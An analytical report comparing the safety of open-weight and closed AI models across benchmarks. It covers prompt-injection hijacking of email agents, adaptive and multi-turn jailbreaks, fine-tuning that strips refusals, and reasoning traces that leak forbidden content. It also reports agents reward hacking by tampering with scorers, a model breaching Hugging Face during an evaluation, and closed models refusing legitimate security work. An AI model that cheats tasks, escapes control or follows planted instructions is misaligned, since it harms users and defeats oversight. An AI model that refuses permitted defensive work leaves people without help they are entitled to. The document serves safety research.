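| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Open | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | Open | 0.55 | – |
| R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 0.48 | 0.87 |
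| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Closed models are not always safer than open ones. On AIR-Bench, Alibaba's open model beat Google's closed one, and all four open models beat xAI's closed Grok 4. On HELM Safety, Meta's open Llama 4 tied with Gemini, and Grok 4 again came last.

Even so, the closed models had a higher mean AIR-Bench score, at 0.74 against 0.63 for the open models. Without Grok 4, the closed models' mean would have been 0.86. Small size cannot explain the gap, because all four open models have more than 100 billion parameters. R1, the largest of the four, scored lowest among them. With only eight models, this may be chance, but it fits differences in developers' training better than differences in size. Reasoning does not explain the order either, since both R1 and Grok 4 are reasoning models.

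Almost all the variation in HELM Safety scores comes from HarmBench, one of its five components, where Future of Life Institute figures range from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. On the other four, every model in the table with a score got at least 0.92. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, a page about one of those four, marks it as saturated, which means that models now score too close to the top for it to separate them. Llama 4 and Gemini were nearly level on HarmBench too, at 0.66 and 0.65, so their tie doesn't come only from the easy tests.

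HELM also ran that component without a system prompt, whereas the models in TELUS Digital's benchmark had to follow a bank's instructions. A model could be good at refusing obviously dangerous requests but poor at keeping to a list of permitted topics. The Qwen family may be an example. Alibaba's model came third on AIR-Bench, while every Qwen model in TELUS Digital's benchmark had an ASR of at least 36.9%, although the versions probably differed.

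High scores on ordinary safety tests don't guarantee resistance to attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned good ratings in normal use on another benchmark, AILuminate, but every model tested did worse when prompts were designed to get around its safeguards. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* suggests that open and closed models can still perform similarly under attack. On one set of attacks that combined text and images, the open Qwen3-VL and the closed Gemini 3 Pro both fell to a safe-response rate of about 60%. GPT-5.2, also closed, kept a rate of 97% in the report's adversarial tests of models that take both text and images. The two closed models therefore differed far more than Gemini and Qwen did.

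The most direct support comes from a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, in which 27 models received requests for help with terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the pilot, concludes that "Open against closed is not the fault line". Claude and Falcon3, an open family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The Falcon3 models have at most ten billion parameters, so TELUS Digital would call them small.

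The pilot included only four closed models, which is too few to compare the groups' averages. It also used single requests that didn't try to trick the models, a much easier test than TELUS Digital's. A larger study by the same organisation covered more than 130 models, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 97 before anyone altered it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. The same model had the highest attack success rate of the seven in the aviation study, so a small open model can evidently be good at refusing to help terrorists but bad at ignoring instructions hidden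 in a document.

Ubicloud, a cloud provider that hosts open models, reports that they match leading models on standard safety benchmarks. It usefully excludes from its scores any prompt that a provider's filter blocks before the model receives it, so closed models get no credit for filters of that kind. But Ubicloud earns money from open models and has a reason to present them well, so its result needs confirmation from someone who does not. By contrast, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open models fared worst in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which also has a commercial interest because it sells AI security services.

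## Tests in which open models did worse than closed ones

Closed models did better than open ones in several tests besides TELUS Digital's. Model size explains little of the difference, because some of the open models that did worse were among the largest and most capable available. Providers' filters may explain much more of it, since testers often ran closed models with filters and open models without them.

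### Agents that follow planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sorting email. An attacker who cannot give the agent orders directly can put them in an email it will read, and hijacks the agent if it obeys.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers two tests of this kind. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open model on 16 June 2026. CAISI had each model work as an office agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It planted attacks among them and recorded whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

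For the first test, CAISI collected 31 attacks that were already public. For each combination of four attacker goals and three places to hide the attacker's instructions, it picked the attack that had worked best against each model in a trial round. This is more realistic than averaging over all 31, because attackers drop the methods that fail. Even so, none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

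In the second test, a program searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI measured how the ASR rose as the program tried more of them. The program needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. CAISI ran the search five times per model, but tested only one attacker's goal and one place to hide the attack, so the order of the models might change with other goals.

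GLM-5.2 would have had a perfect score if CAISI had stopped after the first test. TELUS Digital's benchmark has the same limitation because it sends the same 750 attacks to every model, so GLM 4.7's good result there does not show how well it would resist attacks designed for it.

CAISI's comparison models for security and safeguards included Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2's age does not explain why its defenses failed sooner. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release, so it was not a small, weak model.

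Filters are a more likely explanation. CAISI tested the closed models through their providers' services, with the filters ordinary customers get, but ran the open models on its own servers with no added filters. The open models were also all Chinese and the closed ones American, so the comparison does not show whether the difference comes from openness or from the developer's country.

CAISI left out the filters to match what people get when they run the model themselves, so a business that installs GLM-5.2 and adds nothing to it would face the risk that CAISI measured. A defender of open models could still fairly object that neither filters nor nationality has anything to do with publishing the weights.

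Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly in a similar test by Gray Swan. The test is part of the company's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of safety results launched on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that attacks succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". This cannot be a simple count, because 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number. It is probably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, then:

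p = 1 − (1 − 0.943)^(1/15) ≈ 17%

A single attempt would therefore work about one time in six. That is much lower than 94.3%, but an attacker can easily send 15 emails. Google's newest Gemini models, which are closed, were among the strongest on this test.

### Requests for help with cyberattacks and biology

CAISI also wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, to test whether GLM-5.2 would comply. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. The jailbreaks were of little use to an attacker because they tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

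But when CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), the model never refused, even though a task could run to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and it gave more detail than the American models. CAISI scored only whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the difference in actual danger could be smaller or larger than the difference in scores.

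The non-profit SaferAI found a starker contrast. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This fits CAISI's finding if SaferAI's tasks, like the exploit tasks, had no openly malicious purpose.

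However, security staff also develop exploits to find out whether their own systems are vulnerable, and a model that refuses all such work can't help them. SaferAI's result doesn't show how many of Claude's refusals were over-refusals, which the Artificial Analysis index would penalise.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that safeguards also failed to stop Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Small size does not explain this result, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the test mainly measured ability, and the agencies switched off the filters around the closed American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. The comparison therefore does not show whether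 the closed models would have refused in the form customers use.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time on terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is strong evidence about one model, but weak evidence about open models in general.

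*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a wider survey, describes open and closed models as similar in safety overall, with open models scoring notably lower only on biological risks. This agrees with CAISI on biology and, in other areas, with TELUS Digital's view that openness is not what matters most.

Gray Swan tests 54 models on how well their safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Each score is the chance that a single attempt gets through. Three closed models released in November 2026 had these scores:

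| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even among these three, the highest chemical score is four times the lowest. An average for closed models would therefore depend heavily on how many came from OpenAI and how many from Google. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the protection comes from each model's training and how much from its provider's filters.

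### One model with and without its filters

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, compared versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with the biology filters switched off rarely refused the test requests it should have refused. Every version with the full safeguards meant for customers refused them all, as did an updated version that OpenAI supplied later.

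If a tester had compared the early version, with its filters on, to an open model that had no filters and refused nothing, the closed model would have scored 100 percentage points higher, even though its training had given it almost no advantage on this task. This is an extreme case, limited to one set of requests, and SecureBio notes that earlier OpenAI models it had tested without filters did not behave this way.

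The problem is probably greatest in biology, because OpenAI runs filters specifically for that subject. CAISI's biology comparison tested closed models with whatever such filters their developers had set up. Some of the gap it found may therefore be due to filters, though the assessment gives no way to estimate how much.

One way to measure a filter's effect would be to run an open model with and without one, changing nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close to this by comparing Kimi K3 on its developer's service, which had an active filter, with the same model on another company's service, which had none. However, the model reasoned before answering only on the first service, so any difference could come from the reasoning as well as the filter.

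Besides filters, open and closed models can differ in how much of their reasoning users see. Ubicloud found that Claude Opus 4.8 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra on both standard tests and attacks that adapted to the model. The result is more credible because it runs against Ubicloud's commercial interest in open models. Ubicloud traces part of the gap to the open models' visible reasoning. A model might refuse in its answer but write out the secret or the forbidden content in the reasoning before it.

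An operator could remove some of this risk without retraining the model by hiding those steps from users. It is harder to dismiss Ubicloud's finding that Opus 4.8 resisted adaptive attacks much better than the open models did.

### Attacks that continue over several turns

The best-known study of open models' weakness to multi-turn attacks, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), included only open models. Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight models for the technology company Cisco, using 1,024 single-turn prompts on each as well as multi-turn attacks. A language model judged the results.

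The last column of this table divides the multi-turn ASR by the single-turn ASR.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
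| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. The average attack success rate rose from 13.1% for single-turn attacks to 64.2% for multi-turn ones, so the main finding does not depend on the exact multiples.

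The study tested no closed models, so it cannot show that open models are worse. It describes a "systemic inability" of open models to keep to their rules in long conversations. The data support this for most of the eight models tested, but the same weakness might be just as common in closed models, which Cisco examined in a separate study.

The multi-turn ASRs of the best and worst open models are 67 points apart, and openness cannot explain that gap because both models are open. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of attack. Chang and colleagues used five multi-turn strategies, and changing the strategy moved a model's ASR by at most about 15 points. With any one strategy, the most and least resistant models were at least 56 points apart.

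The researchers attribute the differences mainly to developers' priorities. Google and OpenAI, whose models had the two lowest multi-turn ASRs, emphasized safety more in their technical reports. Mistral stated that its model had no moderation mechanisms, and Meta expected the businesses using Llama to add their own. This explanation supports defenders of open models, since a developer can choose to train an open model more carefully. But the researchers inferred it from the developers' documents after seeing the results, and eight models are too few to test it.

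Multi-turn ASR rose with size among the four models whose names include their parameter counts, from Gemma's one billion to Llama's 70 billion. Size therefore does not explain the results in the way TELUS Digital's findings would suggest. Gemma may have resisted well partly because a model that small struggles to produce what the attacker wants. Age may have hurt Mistral Large 2, which came out in July 2024, but DeepSeek V3.1 was only a few months old at the time of the study and did not do much better.

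TELUS Digital praised GLM 4.7, a later model in the same line as GLM-4.5-Air. Only 7.4% of single-turn attacks succeeded against GLM-4.5-Air, but nearly half of multi-turn attacks did. GLM 4.7 may have improved. Still, if TELUS Digital used only single-turn attacks, a bank should test GLM 4.7 in longer conversations before relying on its score.

The two companies' ASRs are not directly comparable. Qwen3 32B's single-turn ASR of 12.7% in Cisco's test is far below the ASR of any Qwen model in TELUS Digital's benchmark, but the models in that benchmark also had to follow a bank's rules. Cisco's judge was also more lenient in at least one respect, because it passed models that turned a harmful request into a harmless one. TELUS Digital would probably fail some of those replies for engaging with the topic.

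Cisco has a commercial interest too. The researchers ran the tests with a Cisco security product and recommend that businesses buy the kind of protection Cisco sells.

### The public contest and the headlines

Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models through a contest, which it relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants do not know which model they are attacking, so a developer's reputation should not affect how hard they try.

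In the round held from 16 to 27 November, 24 models took part. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing in 11.4%. This 38-fold difference is between the two ends of the ranking, not between the averages for open and closed models.

Several things besides openness could have contributed to the gap. Nvidia makes larger Nemotron models than the Super version, and OpenAI may have had filters running that Nemotron lacked. Contestants who found one model easy might also have returned to it with methods they knew would work. Bias against Nvidia is a less likely explanation, because Faisal reports that Gray Swan is working with the company on 12 more benchmarks.

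Whitehead is partly right to describe open models as "Faring Worst" in his headline about the tracker. His article is about how models behave as agents, and the tracker's test of reward hacking is one way to check his claim. Reward hacking means cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

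The two models that cheated most were closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8% of scenarios) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%). The four open models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of scenarios. The seven models that cheated least were also closed, and all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

On average, though, the open models did worse. The lowest average that four models with that range could have is:

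(3 × 16.6% + 44.1%) ÷ 4 ≈ 23.5%

Faisal and Gray Swan together give exact scores for most of the 16 closed models. Even if each of the others did as badly as its rank allows, the closed average would be only about 22%. The headline is therefore correct about the two groups overall, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that the worst models were open.

Filters are a less likely explanation for this result. Nobody was attacking the models, and a filter that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to stop an agent from cheating on an ordinary task. Release date may matter more, because Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. There were also only four open models, so choosing one or two different ones could have changed the average considerably.

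CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) has an even broader headline. "Manipulation" could mean attacking a model with prompts or altering the model itself. The headline is clearly right about altering models, because that requires access to the weights. For prompt attacks, it is a reasonable summary of the averages in several tests, but many individual models are exceptions.

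### Closed models that failed

Defenders of open models can also point out that some closed models are easy to break. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks four closed models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

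Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score in TELUS Digital's benchmark, with an attack success rate of 1.3%. A model can evidently resist nearly all of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against someone with a few hundred dollars and a specific goal. A buyer who chose Gemini over an open model because of that score might get less protection than expected.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had similar results. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for serious attacks. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that this took less than 12 hours on each platform. The providers control all four services and can filter them.

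Neither FAR.AI's four-model ranking nor the GAO's investigation included an open model, so they cannot show that open models are just as safe. But they weaken the assumption that a provider's control makes a closed model safe. In FAR.AI's ranking, two closed models withstood testing and two did not. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between open and closed averages.

Developers of open models can also respond to poor results, but mostly before release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls. After release, Z.ai controls only the version on its own service.

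## Safeguards that users of an open model can remove

TELUS Digital attacked each of the 34 models as its developer had released it, but anyone who downloads an open model can change it. They can retrain it to refuse less, run it without a filter, and keep using it after the developer finds a flaw. A benchmark of released models cannot measure the effect of any of this.

The benchmark measured the risk to a company that uses a model honestly, such as a bank that wants its chatbot to follow the rules when a fraudster tries to trick it. A fraudster could instead download the same model and use an altered copy to write scam messages. He would have no rules to get round, because he would write the system prompt himself and could retrain the model. The model's attack success rate (ASR) therefore does not indicate how much it would help him.

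CAISI acknowledges this limit in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It tested only models with their trained refusals intact, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because they cover misuse "through prompting alone". Misuse may be much easier than these results indicate. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but an altered copy might refuse none.

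### Losing safety by accident

Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) write that fine-tuning, a routine step, is known to remove a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-meaning developers don't realise that they are deploying a less safe model. A bank that fine-tunes a model on polite conversations about mortgages could therefore end up with a chatbot that is easier to exploit than the model it downloaded. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the same parameters that produce refusals, and the mortgage conversations contain no refusals to reinforce that behaviour.

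It is hard to predict how much safety a particular model will lose. Fraser and colleagues found that safety results varied surprisingly widely after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A good result for one fine-tuned version may not apply to the next, so the bank has to test the exact version it plans to use, and test again whenever it retrains.

TELUS Digital lists the same weakness among the lessons of its study. Its benchmark scored models as released, so the point probably rests on research like this rather than on the 620,000 attacks. The company sells repeat testing and benefits from the warning, but independent researchers support it. GLM 4.7's good result applies to the model as Zhipu AI released it, so a business that fine-tunes the model should not rely on that result.

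Closed models have this problem too, because some providers let customers fine-tune them. Fraser and colleagues cite GPT-4o, whose provider screens customers' training data for explicitly harmful examples. Harmless data passes this screen but can still weaken the model's refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot on requests for help with terrorism, cites a case in which researchers deliberately removed a commercial model's safeguards through a paid fine-tuning service.

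A bank that wants to fine-tune a model therefore does not avoid the problem by choosing a closed one. The difference still matters for a criminal, because the provider of a closed model can inspect his training data, filter what the fine-tuned model produces and close his account. Nobody has that control over an open model that he runs on his own computer.

### Removing safeguards on purpose

Deliberate fine-tuning has much larger effects. Fraser and colleagues summarise experiments by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, who cheaply retrained three sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat and Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct to comply with harmful requests. The models refused all the unsafe instructions before retraining and about 1% of them afterwards. If every reply other than a refusal counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR would have risen from 0% to about 99%, which is higher than the worst score in TELUS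 Digital's benchmark. Other researchers removed a model's safeguards in a similar way and found that it kept its other abilities.

Those models date from 2023, and more recent evidence comes from the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. Two of its 27 models were altered copies of open models, which third parties had made and posted on public sites for anyone to download. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of replies were full refusals. If each model received the same number of requests, the 25 unaltered models refused about 61% of the time:

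(27 × 57% − 11%) ÷ 25 ≈ 61%

Here 11% is the most that the first altered copy can have refused. The second refused nothing.

Two altered copies are too few to show how often removal works, and people presumably share successful attempts more than failed ones. Tech Against Terrorism reports that removing safeguards sometimes makes a model perform measurably worse, and that the outcome is less certain for the largest models. People nevertheless removed the safeguards from some large open models within days of release. It is not publicly known whether safeguards are harder to remove from the newest and largest models.

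Size also gives some protection. Kimi K3, for example, is far too big for a home computer, so a lone criminal could not run an altered copy himself. But a company in a country with lax rules could host an altered copy and sell access to anyone.

### A model that cannot be recalled

When someone finds a new way to get around a closed model's safeguards, the provider can change the model or its filters for every customer. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a poor result, but both models are closed, so xAI and Google can respond to it.

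The developer of an open model can also publish a corrected version. A bank will probably install it because it wants a safe chatbot. A fraudster will keep the old version, so the correction won't reach the users it is meant to stop.

The same problem limits what Z.ai could achieve by delaying GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights. Anyone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can try to undo the training.

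Attackers may not need to go that far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models, so an independent test would be more persuasive. Still, the result is consistent with CAISI's finding that the previous model, GLM-5.2, never refused to help develop exploits when it worked as an agent.

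### What an altered copy could do

Once users remove an open model's safeguards, the danger depends on what the model can do and how far its abilities exceed those of models people can already download. An altered copy of a weak model will comply with any request but perform most tasks poorly.

On that measure, open models have become more worrying. SaferAI tested abilities as well as refusals, and estimated that on cybersecurity and biology tasks GLM-5.2 was just a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model, a document setting out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai considered, before releasing the weights, what an altered copy could do.

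The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber abilities as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. This gap limits how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability away from criminals. Even if Anthropic builds a model that can write exploits and guards it perfectly, an open model with similar skill may be available within about half a year.

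GLM-5.3 followed this pattern. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the Claude model five months before their analysis and had given only selected users access. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 successful exploits for the Claude model. If both models had 410 attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

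However, a capable model without reliable safeguards does not necessarily lead to attacks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the argument for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

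### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous its own open model, gpt-oss, could become in an attacker's hands before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) assesses the model without relying on its refusals. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, as a well-equipped attacker would, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

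The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level of dangerous ability. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than existing open models did, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better argument than a low ASR for releasing an open model, because it still holds if every safeguard fails. But it assumes that OpenAI's researchers got as much out of the model as any attacker could. They had more skill and computing power than most criminals, but attackers have had gpt-oss since August 2025 and can use methods that nobody knew then. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the result.

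The comparison with existing open models has another weakness. Each new release may add only a little to what is already available, but the next developer then compares its model with a higher baseline. If ten releases in a row each made open models 5% more capable (an invented figure), the total increase would be 63%, although no single developer had made a big difference:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss. The same test on GLM-5.3 might well give a different result, because that model comes close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

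Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a powerful open model to try removing the model's safeguards before release and to publish the result. In 2026 it knew of no major open release whose developer had done this. OpenAI's study comes close, but it measured how dangerous an altered model would be, not how hard the model was to alter. The danger matters more for a decision about release, because a developer that expects its safeguards to fail can still release a model that is harmless without them.

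### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also build safeguards that are hard to remove, for example by filtering the training data so that the model never learns certain facts about, say, dangerous pathogens. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and further training can undo that. If the model never learned the facts, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists data filtering among five current safeguard practices. Two of the others, monitoring and access control, depend on someone running the service, so they do not work on a copy that an attacker runs himself.

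An attacker who already has the documents that were filtered out can train the model on them or include them in his prompt. A developer may be able to leave out a specialised body of facts without much harm to the model's other uses, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. Filtering is therefore poorly suited to preventing exploits like GLM-5.3's, because a model trained on no material about software flaws would be a poor programming assistant.

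A developer could also try to build refusals into a model so deeply that removing them would ruin its abilities. Tech Against Terrorism calls this one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety and says that no developer of open models has convincingly demonstrated a solution in public. Until one does, anyone assessing a capable open model should assume that a determined user can remove its refusals.

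### Open models in the hands of defenders

Security staff also need capable models, and providers' safeguards sometimes block their requests. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where many developers publish open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours instead of the usual days. This also meant that the analysis did not send the stolen passwords or other sensitive data in the log outside the company.

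GLM-5.2 was useful here because it did not refuse work that looked like hacking, which is also why it did badly in SaferAI's test. A filter based only on the text of a request can't reliably distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone planning one. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests.

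Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had attacked its network. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models, whose weights were private, had done so during an evaluation. The attack shows that keeping the weights private is not enough to keep a model under control. It is weak evidence about how well closed models resist criminals, because it was an accident during testing and not a customer's misuse.

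Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues from the episode that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, he says, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

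The incident supports Delangue on one point, since an open model clearly helped a defender when closed ones would not. It does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face has skilled staff and the hardware to run a large model, and most hospitals have neither. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models. In its disclosure, the company was more cautious than Delangue and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

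Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights. Anthropic gave trusted security teams early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The drawback is that Anthropic decides whom to trust. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. Selective access serves volunteers who maintain widely used programs much less well than large software companies that Anthropic already knows.

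### "Not less safe" for a bank and for a criminal

The bank may be as well protected with a resistant open model as with a closed one if it puts filters around the model, applies the developer's corrections and tests again after any fine-tuning, though it has to do more of the work itself. Other people can remove the safeguards from their own copies without affecting the bank's chatbot, but the bank may have to deal with the scams they write.

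The sentence is wrong for a criminal who has his own copy of a model capable enough to cause serious harm. To misuse an equally capable closed model, he would have to get past safeguards that its provider can improve, and he would risk losing his account. The difference is small when the open model is weak or when equally capable models are already available to download, which was OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss.

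TELUS Digital's ranking may even be backwards for the risk that users remove a model's safeguards. Qwen 2.5 7B, the easiest model in the benchmark to exploit, is small and old, and a criminal would gain little by removing its few remaining refusals. GLM 4.7 resisted attacks better than many closed models, but it is larger and newer than Qwen. If its refusals can be removed as other models' were, it would be more useful to a criminal.

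## Whether reasoning makes a model harder to exploit

A bank that uses a model as released can still choose one that reasons before it answers, and the benchmark suggests that it should. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against reasoning models and 55.1% of the time against the others. TELUS Digital reports that this 35-point gap holds in all 15 attack categories.

The gap therefore does not come from one or two unusual categories. But the same models appear in every category, so the 15 results are much weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments. If the reasoning models happened to come from more careful developers, they would probably do better in every category anyway. Because the categories group attacks by their goal, reasoning might still not help against some methods of attack.

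It is also unclear exactly which models belong to each group. Many recent models can answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting, and TELUS Digital does not explain in its announcement how it classified them.

### How reasoning could stop an attack

Suppose a customer hides a request for a share tip in a long, confusing message to the bank's chatbot. A model without reasoning starts writing its reply immediately. A reasoning model can first restate the request in plain words and check it against its instructions, which forbid investment advice. Its reply can then draw on these steps, so the confusing wording is less likely to hide the request.

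A model may not use its reasoning this way unless its developer trains it to. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training of this kind, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. It had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave the model prompts that raised safety questions, put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, and collected the model's reasoning and answers. A second model, which could see the rules, filtered out poor examples.
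3. It deleted the rules from the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The model had to learn to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. It had the model answer more prompts, scored the answers with the second model, and used the scores to reinforce good reasoning.

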